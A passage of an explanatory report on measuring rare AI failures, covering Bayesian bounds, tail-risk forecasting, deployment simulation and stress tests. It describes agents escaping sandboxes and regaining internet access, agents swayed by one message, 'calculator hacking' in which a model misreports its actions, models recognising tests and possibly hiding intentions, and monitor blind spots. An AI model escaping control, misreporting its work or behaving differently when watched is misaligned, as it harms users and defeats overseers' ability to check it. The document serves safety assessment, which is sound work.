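The Bayesian approach also forecasts future runs directly. Under a flat prior, after n clean runs, the chance that the next t runs will all be clean is n/(n + t). An agent with 1,000 clean runs has a 50% chance of another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of another million.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

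Specifying a full prior distribution requires an assessor to claim more than they know. They might defend the statement "I am 90% confident that this agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs", but not the exact shape of the distribution. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only the statement. The assessor considers every prior distribution that fits it and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give.

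Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering target, ε, and let p be the less demanding limit that the assessor wants to claim. If the test has no failures, the worst prior puts all its weight on two rates. A good system is only just good enough to meet the target, and a bad one is only just bad enough to break the limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. The confidence that the rate is within the limit after n clean runs is then at least:

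θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the ordinary calculation, a company needs 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

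The same formula works for an AI agent. Suppose the target is one failure in 100,000 runs, and an assessor wants to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the agent meets the target needs about 750 runs without a failure. One who starts at 50% needs about 3,000, and one who starts at 10% needs about 5,200. In this example, the rule of three requires 3,000 runs, about the same as for the assessor who starts at 50%.

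If an assessor's only belief is that a system meets its target failure rate, failure-free runs can't justify claiming a lower rate. With a target of one in 100,000, for example, even a billion such runs would not justify a claim of one in a million.

A single failure also greatly increases the number of runs needed. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence also believes that no agent of this kind could fail less than once in a million runs. After one failure, that assessor needs about 7,700 runs in total instead of 750. Under the worst prior, a good agent would almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the agent is bad. The size of the increase depends on the assumed minimum failure rate, so an assessor has to defend that rate as carefully as the 90% confidence.

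The method is easy to misuse because the worst-case prior depends on what is being calculated. For example, the worst prior for stating confidence in a limit is not the worst for predicting the average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues found that reusing a worst-case prior from one calculation in another makes the results too optimistic.

Vague records can have the same effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can intervene when a self-driving car plans something dangerous. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Under one set of prior beliefs, an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred loses all confidence after a single failure and can never regain it, however many correct decisions follow. An assessor who knows only that some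 failure occurred can regain confidence after a finite number of correct decisions, and so reaches a more favourable conclusion with less information. The extreme result disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, but that requires evidence about each kind. An AI developer that logs "one failure" without its type may therefore be less cautious than it believes.

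Conservative bounds suit a staged release. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free operation raises the conservative bound on future performance. This limits harm while there is little evidence.

Finding a basis for a prior confidence of 90% is harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as a device that stops the car. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a sandbox with no physical connection to the internet. Training a model to respect its limits provides much weaker support, because nobody has a comparable way to verify the result.

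### The limits of failure-free testing

In 1993, two papers argued that testing could never establish the reliability that society demanded of its most critical software. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in civil aircraft to occur less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

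Littlewood and Strigini showed that prior beliefs don't easily make up for limited testing. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million more. In their worked example, the assessor must have believed before the test that the chance of surviving a million hours was about 46%, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

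Both papers also examined the usual substitutes for long tests:

- **A good track record.** If a development method has succeeded every time in n projects, and the assessor starts with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer with five acceptable models behind it, that is 86%.
- **Fixing faults as they appear.** Engineers find the frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, finding the last fault that mattered would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.
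- **Redundancy.** If separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer follows the majority, the chance of a joint failure looks tiny, provided the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are difficult for everyone.

Redundancy matters most for AI because developers layer their monitors. Two monitors that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their errors were independent, but could miss the full 1% if they had the same blind spots. A developer can learn which figure is closer to the truth only by testing the monitors together.

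The lowest failure probability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available about it and how much testing is practical. Readers often took the 1993 argument to set this limit at about one in 10,000, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set any such number.

### What carries over to AI

By that standard, AI developers are better placed than aircraft makers to verify moderate targets. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their extreme target takes only 1.3 years. AI agents partly fit this description, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At an assumed cost of $1 a run, a developer could show a failure rate below one in 10,000 for $30,000 and below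 one in a million for $3 million. Showing a rate below one in a billion would cost $3 billion, so the limit remains, but many useful claims don't require rates that low.

When assessors can run many tests, doubts about the tests themselves matter more. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that confidence then depended on the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result was correct. For AI agents, the oracle is often another model reading transcripts. If an assessor suspects that this model can't recognise an escape, more runs with no reported escapes won't remove that doubt, and a surprisingly long series of them may even strengthen it.

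Test runs also have to resemble real use, including in length. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that reliability measured in one environment does not predict reliability in another. A thousand clean ten-minute runs add up to about 167 agent-hours, but they provide little information about an agent that customers leave working for two days, which may meet obstacles that a short run never reaches.

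The assumption of independence is weaker still. Developers often run the same task many times, and an agent that behaves well on a task once will probably do so again. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective runs = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes are within a task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 50 tasks, 20 runs each and ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 runs count as about 95 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If the outcomes within each task are identical, the runs count as only 50, and the bound is about 6%. The developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures and has to use earlier tests in which some runs failed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this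 problem by including the assessor's doubts about whether one failure makes the next more likely.

Agents that communicate are not independent trials. If the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case had all behaved well, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.25% on the failure rate. But one persuasive message could have changed hundreds of outcomes, so the group was closer to a single trial than to 1,200. It is safer to count each isolated group of agents as one run.

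The most serious difference from aircraft is that models change every few months. If a developer gives every new version 1,000 clean runs but starts counting from zero each time, its 95% upper bound on the failure rate will never fall below about 0.3%.

### Borrowing evidence from older versions

Starting from zero discards evidence that is probably worth something, while treating old and new versions as identical claims too much. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each older run counts as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the current version has 1,000 clean runs and each of five older versions also has 1,000. At a weight of 0.2, the effective sample is:

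1,000 + 5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2,000

The bound falls from 0.3% to 0.15%. Older failures have to count at the same weight, so a single failure in one of the older versions would add 0.2 of a failure and, under a flat prior, raise the bound to about 0.17%.

The bound depends as much on the weight as on the data. It is 0.3% with a weight of zero and 0.05% with a weight of one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that such arguments need a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and that none existed. There is still no standard measure for AI models, but a developer can support its choice of weight in several ways.

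The developer can check the weight it gives older versions against its past releases. For each one, it would calculate the bound from the versions before it at a weight of 0.2, then see whether the failure rate later observed stayed below that bound. This works best for common, mild failures, where there are enough events to compare. To use the same weight for severe failures, the developer has to assume that they carry over between versions to a similar degree.

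It can also examine what prevented failures in the older runs. If a sandbox blocked every attempt and hasn't changed since, the old runs are good evidence about the sandbox. Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument for cars, where a simple safety subsystem might keep the overall failure rate steady while the driving software changes. They add that new driving software changes which failures the subsystem has to handle. A more capable agent may likewise try attacks that didn't occur in the older runs.

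A sensible rule would give older runs zero weight when estimating the rate of any failure that depends on an ability the older model lacked. For example, a model that could not find unknown software flaws would have stayed in its sandbox whatever its inclinations, so its clean record is no evidence that a successor with that ability will stay in its own. The developer should choose the other weights before it sees the new results, and publish the bound calculated with all older runs at zero weight alongside the pooled bound.

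Zhao and colleagues treat the problem more formally by having the assessor state how confident they are that a new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. An assessor who is certain needs no further miles, one who is 99% confident needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version itself but has only a comparison for the new one.

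Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles by the old version weaken the case for the new one, because an extraordinarily good record makes it more likely that the old version was exceptional, and so less likely that the new one matches it. Evidence about the old version can't replace tests of the new one unless the assessor is almost certain that the change did no harm.

### Scoring near misses

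Near misses provide another source of evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used them since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which estimates how close events at nuclear plants came to damaging a reactor's core. For example, if a plant loses its outside power supply while a backup generator is under repair, analysts enter those facts into a model of the plant, keep the normal failure probabilities for all other equipment, and calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage. The regulator treats an event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

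An AI developer could score its near misses in the same way:

1. Define the accident, such as an agent taking control of an outside company's server.
2. List the barriers that still stood between the near miss and the accident.
3. Estimate the chance that each barrier would have failed, given that the earlier ones had.
4. Multiply these chances to get the score. If there were several routes to the accident, add the results for routes that could not have happened together.

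Suppose an agent gets out of its sandbox and tries to log in to an outside server. Staff would have failed to stop it in time in 25% of such cases, and the server's own controls would then have failed in 20%. The score is 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05. If the developer had three other near misses that year, with scores of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.01, the total is:

0.05 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.18 expected accidents

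At the same level of activity, that suggests about one accident every five or six years. The absence of accidents alone would have given only an upper bound of three a year. The estimate still has to be corrected for missed events. If the developer detects 40% of its near misses, and the undetected ones are equally dangerous, the estimate rises to 0.45 accidents a year.

The method's main weakness is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Nuclear analysts have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. Few developers know how often an alert reaches someone who stops the run, and the record from July 2026 is not encouraging. If every score in the example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the total could range from 0.06 to 0.54. One event accounts for more than half of the total, so a different judgement about that event would change the result more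 than leaving out any of the others.

If analysts skip the condition in step 3, the multiplication also treats barriers as more independent than they are. Unlike a pump, an agent that has defeated one control may already be looking for a way around the next. An agent that can escape a well-built sandbox is also more likely than average to defeat a server's access controls, so using average failure rates for the later barriers would make the score too low. Analysts can also leave a route out of the model, just as OpenAI's repairs in early July left agents another way to the internet.

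Counting actual accidents in full alongside probability-weighted near misses overestimates the expected number of accidents. Suppose 100 events each had a 5% chance of becoming an accident, and five did. Scoring those five as 1 and the other 95 as 0.05 gives a total of 9.75, almost double the correct figure of 5. Analysts should either score every event, including the accidents, by the chance it had before the outcome was known, or count only the accidents.

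The scores can still help a developer decide what to repair. In the example, the event that scored 0.10 deserves attention first unless its score is badly wrong, even if nobody trusts the total of 0.18. The developer can then replace the most influential guess with a measurement by repeatedly running agents against the relevant barrier, with a dummy target behind it.

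## Measuring rare model behaviour before it causes harm

Popular AI models answer billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching one, but a billion queries would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. If the test finds none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, which would mean three million dangerous answers in a billion queries. Developers can run bigger tests, but researchers have also found ways to learn more from each query and to aim queries where failures are likely.

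### More than a pass or a fail

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries from a standard benchmark, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per query, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses per query, it answered 74% of the queries harmfully at least once. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1% to 27%.

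Queries that pass on one attempt can therefore carry very different risks. A query that draws out a harmful answer once in 20 attempts will pass 95% of the time, and one that does so once in a billion will almost always pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the share of a query's responses that show a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability, *p*. A developer that measures *p* for every query can see how likely each one is to produce the behaviour, even if none did so during the test.

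### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test:

1. Draw the test queries at random from the same population that the model will face after release.
2. Measure *p* for each query.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* and spreads out the tiny values. For example, a probability of one in a million scores −2.6, and one in a thousand scores −1.9.
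4. Rank the queries and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of each query's rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment, then convert the score back to a probability with *p* = e<sup>−e<sup>−score</sup></sup>.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods worse than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the highest score rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

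Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a score of −1.5 at the top 1 in 100 and −1.0 at the top 1 in 1,000. The score rises by 0.5 for each factor of ten, so the forecast is:

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.0 | 0.066 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 0.37 |

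The worst query in the test produces the behaviour about once in 15 attempts, while the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it more than a third of the time. If the ten worst test queries all lie on the line, a developer trying each only once would have had a 77% chance of seeing no failure.

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test. If the highest score had been −1.1 instead of −1.0, with the other point unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.26. With −0.9, it would be 0.48.

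The same line also helps forecast the chance that a deployment produces the behaviour at least once. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Anthropic released these models in 2024, and they are now several generations old.

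When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% did, and the average miss was about 50-fold (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both overall figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than 3,000-fold on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and in absolute terms the average miss was less than two percentage points.

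The forecast was too low 34% of the time, so a developer that relied on it would often underestimate the danger. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

To save computing, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate in a single pass through the model. Real harmful answers can take many forms, so in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such a response more than half the time.

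Sampling whole responses removes much of the saving, because each query needed 100 to 500 of them. A test of 1,000 queries would therefore require at least 100,000 responses, as many as asking 100,000 different queries once, though it would show the developer which queries fail often. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning unpromising queries early, since only the ten highest scores matter. The single-pass shortcut is also hard to apply to newer models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final sentence depends on which of many possible chains of reasoning came first.

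### Reaching a rare behaviour in steps

Subset simulation, a method that engineers developed for rare structural failures, breaks one tiny probability into several larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models in a system called RareTrap. One behaviour the paper studies is runaway length, where a model writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. This wastes computing but isn't otherwise dangerous.

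RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and ranks the responses by length. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest responses and makes small random changes to them, accepting a new prompt only if its response is at least as long as the shortest of those 100. This produces a new group of 1,000, all from the top tenth of the original distribution. RareTrap repeats the process until at least a tenth of a group reaches the target length, then multiplies the shares together. If it completes three levels at 0.1 each and 30% of the last group reaches the target, the estimate is:

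0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003

A run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced results close to this example. The successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000, which gave an estimated probability of 3.35 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 evaluations, 1,000 for the first group and 900 for each of the other three.

At a rate of 0.0003, directly sampling 3,700 random prompts would produce about one runaway response on average, and none about a third of the time. A developer would need about 37,000 prompts to expect 11 runaway responses, enough for a standard error of about 30%. The standard error of subset simulation is harder to state because the prompts at each level descend from the same 100 survivors and resemble one another. But the advantage of subset simulation grows quickly as the behaviour gets rarer. For a behaviour 1,000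 times rarer, it would need three more levels, or 6,400 evaluations in total, while direct sampling would need 37 million.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases where the behaviour was common enough to measure both ways. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Nobody has yet shown that RareTrap works for much rarer events, and Eshra and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy there.

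Their prompts are also artificial. A mathematical procedure strings together 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. When the researchers changed which model supplied the vocabulary, the estimated probability changed by as much as a factor of 100. For one Nvidia model, it fell from 55% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues say that a new set of prompts changes the quantity being measured, so neither figure is the model's true failure rate. They present their results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

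Subset simulation also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees. Length is ideal, but an agent either reaches a forbidden server or doesn't, so a developer would have to define a series of partial steps, such as looking for a network route, finding one and sending a request. The method could miss agents that skip the intermediate steps.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful response to one particular query. They use importance sampling, in which researchers sample from a version of the model that misbehaves often, then correct for the exaggeration. To make the unsafe version, they add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. Each harmful response then counts according to the ratio:

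weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

Suppose the unsafe model gives 200 harmful responses out of 500, and each is 4,000 times as likely under the unsafe model as under the original. Each has a weight of 1/4,000, so the estimate for the original model is:

200 × (1/4,000) / 500 = 0.0001

At that rate, a direct sample of 500 responses would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It worked for harmful answers and for two milder faults, flattery and invented facts.

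The unsafe model has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. If the original occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe model almost never gives, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. If the sample does include one, its very large weight will dominate the result. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models, or by using the unsafe one only for the opening words. They choose the settings automatically to keep the estimate stable.

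They also found that the probability for one query is a poor guide to the probability for similar queries. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Harmless changes in wording shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from less than one in a million to 19%. A framework that lists approved results for particular test queries would offer little protection, because users will phrase the same request differently.

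Estimates from many queries are more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But they appear to have split the set by individual rewording. If so, almost every query in the second group was closely related to one in the first, which makes the test much easier than predicting behaviour on a new kind of request.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models but outside evaluators mostly can't. The tests covered only small models answering single queries without reasoning first. Angell and colleagues have worked out how to extend the mathematics to longer conversations and to models that reason before answering, but they have not tested these extensions.

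### Replaying real conversations

None of these experiments used the queries that people send to a current product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that does. OpenAI takes real conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. After release, OpenAI repeats the counts on real traffic to check its forecasts.

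OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of misbehaviour. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for two earlier models were retrospective. The median error was 1.5-fold, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

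The results look strongest for misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half between models. In the categories where a comparison was possible, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all categories, it was right 84% of the time.

The simulation did less well against the crude assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation's forecast was better for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but no better overall. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. A developer can't use that distinction before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change that much. It would be sensible to publish the old rate beside the forecast and investigate any large difference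 between them.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error, and most of their other large ones, to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they believe was the main cause, but confirming the improvement would require a forecast for a later model.

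Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. However, this is only one case, it was tested in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour right at that limit could occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10%. They suggest deliberately sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, which would involve the kind of reweighting used in importance sampling.

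### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. A developer can't safely let an unreleased agent act on live systems to find out whether it would damage them. OpenAI instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI gave that model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

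The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a judging model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With the extra information, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without that information, it did so 11.6% of the time. The judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may have shared some blind spots.

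A simulation that is realistic for ordinary coding work may not be realistic during an escape. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when the new agent takes a very different path, as it would in an escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained internet access through a previously unknown software flaw. A model simulating that software could hardly have included a flaw that nobody knew about. To test for this kind of failure, a developer needs to run real software in a sealed environment.

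### When a model recognises the test

A measured rate is misleading if the model behaves better because it has recognised a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. For every traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones.

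The model's written reasoning also showed signs of test awareness. In traditional tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. This reasoning sometimes affected what it did. In the simulated conversations, the rates on all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

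This is a strong argument for building tests from real conversations where possible. It applies less well to the rare-event methods above, since prompts made of random tokens or lists of harmful requests look nothing like ordinary traffic. It also doesn't cover the opposite mistake, as when Claude models treated the real internet as part of a simulation, and a model that believes it is in a test may take more risks or fewer.

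### Deciding which errors cost more

To choose between estimation methods, a developer has to score their errors. Suppose the true rate of a behaviour is one in a million. One method estimates one in 100,000 and another estimates one in ten million, so both are wrong by a factor of ten. Squared error penalises the overestimate 100 times as heavily, although the underestimate is more likely to get someone hurt. Scores that use logarithms penalise both equally, but they are undefined when a method estimates zero, as methods for rare events often do.

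Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *r*, the penalty is:

∫<sub>q</sub><sup>r</sup> (t − q)(t + ε)<sup>−α</sup> dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α determines how much larger the penalty is for underestimates than for overestimates. At α = 1.5, the penalty for a tenfold error is about the same in either direction. At α = 2, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is nearly five times that for a tenfold overestimate, and the penalty for the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking would be about eight times that for a 21-fold overestimate. A further weight keeps more common behaviours from dominating an average across many behaviours.

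Changing α can change which method scores better. Parulekar and Liu compared their own method, whose estimates scatter around the true value, with an older one that tends to overestimate. At α = 1.5, theirs did better on two models and about equally well on a third. At α = 2, the older method did better because it seldom underestimated, which is the more heavily penalised error. A framework should therefore fix the penalty for each kind of error before anyone compares methods. Otherwise, a developer could choose the score that favours its preferred answer.

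Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that overestimates may be preferable in audits of catastrophic risk. There is a case for instead using the more accurate method and adding a separate margin for measurement error, because that margin would be visible, unlike a bias. In their experiments, the older method's bias was greatest for the rarest events, so a developer that relied on it would have unintentionally applied a different safety margin to each behaviour.

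The experiments used models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial model, and measured the chance that a particular token would come next. Even the "true" rates were uncertain because they came from about 4.3 billion random samples. A one-in-a-billion event would have appeared only about four times, giving its estimated rate a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a certificate of safety.

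### When the inputs change

All these estimates depend on a stated set of inputs, which users can change after release. Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary queries, but once in 100 queries from people trying to make it fail. If one query in 100,000 comes from such people, the overall rate is 1.1 failures per million. If a new jailbreak spreads and their share rises to one in 1,000, the rate rises to 11 per million, although the model hasn't changed.

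Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The researchers argue that past queries may represent future ones well enough for many kinds of risk, and that developers could draw their test queries from earlier use or a small trial release. They also propose repeating the forecast during deployment, so that a developer can check the line against new queries and stop before the forecast risk gets too high.

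Williams and colleagues found that changes in the conversations caused less of their error than flaws in the simulation. But their data came from successive models in one series, and they caution that the result may not hold after a major change in what a model can do. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting its instructions to the model. They therefore recommend using the most recent conversations available. Their data left out business customers, coding agents, users who had opted out and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates don't cover them.

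OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get the private conversations its method uses. When Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Estimates based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An outsider could use these estimates to question a developer's figures, but not to replace them.

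### Behaviour that nobody measured

A developer can estimate the rate of a behaviour only after defining it. OpenAI's automated search for new misbehaviour helps find behaviours that haven't been defined, but it depends on a model detecting problems in a reply, often from the written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to follow, or that the models may learn to hide their intentions.

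The grader's mistakes also matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one innocent reply in 10,000. In a million replies, it would flag about 100 innocent ones and at most ten real ones. The developer would report a rate about ten times too high, and might see no improvement even after fixing the problem completely. People should check a sample of the flagged replies by hand, which is practical with only about 110 of them.

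A framework can deal with much of this by requiring every estimated rate to come with the source and dates of the inputs, the exact definition of the behaviour, the grader's error rate and the lowest rate at which anyone has checked the method. It should also list the changes that make the estimate out of date, such as a new tool or a new group of customers, because the old conversations contain no examples of either.

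## Stress-testing safeguards and organisations

Once an AI agent misbehaves, a monitor may catch it, an engineer may stop the run, or the alert may sit unread until morning. A stress test puts safeguards or an organisation through a severe scenario to find out whether they hold, however unlikely the scenario is. It concerns the second term of this product:

chance of harm = chance of the scenario × chance that the safeguards fail in it

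Measurements of rare behaviour, such as tail probabilities, help with the first term. Suppose a developer can say only that an agent has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of escaping this year. If monitors and staff would stop nine in ten escapes, the chance of harm falls tenfold at both ends, even though the developer has learned nothing more about how likely an escape is.

A stress test can also expose specific faults that don't show up in any failure rate, such as an on-call engineer who isn't authorised to stop a run.

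### How bank stress tests work

In February 2009, investors did not know which American banks could survive the financial crisis. The US government responded by testing the 19 largest in four stages:

1. **Common scenario.** Regulators described a recession worse than most forecasters expected, in which house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010.
2. **Projected losses.** Each bank estimated its losses in that recession, and supervisors checked and adjusted the figures. The total came to about $600 billion over two years.
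3. **Required response.** Ten of the 19 banks had to raise about $75 billion between them within six months.
4. **Publication.** The regulators published the results for each bank by name.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) report in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that observers widely considered the test credible. They think it was critical that the US Treasury offered capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough privately. Without that offer, a bad result might have started the panic the test was meant to prevent.

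The Federal Reserve tests large banks every year, and the results help determine how much capital each must hold. In 2025, it tested 22 banks against a scenario with 10% unemployment and a one-third fall in house prices. It projected that the banks would lose more than $550 billion in total, but that each would stay above its minimum capital requirement.

Bank stress tests are mostly calculations. They estimate whether a bank has enough money to absorb its losses, but not whether its managers would act in time. For an AI developer, how quickly staff can act and what authority they have may matter as much as the strength of its sandbox, so it also has to run exercises that test how they respond.

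### Tests that institutions passed before they failed

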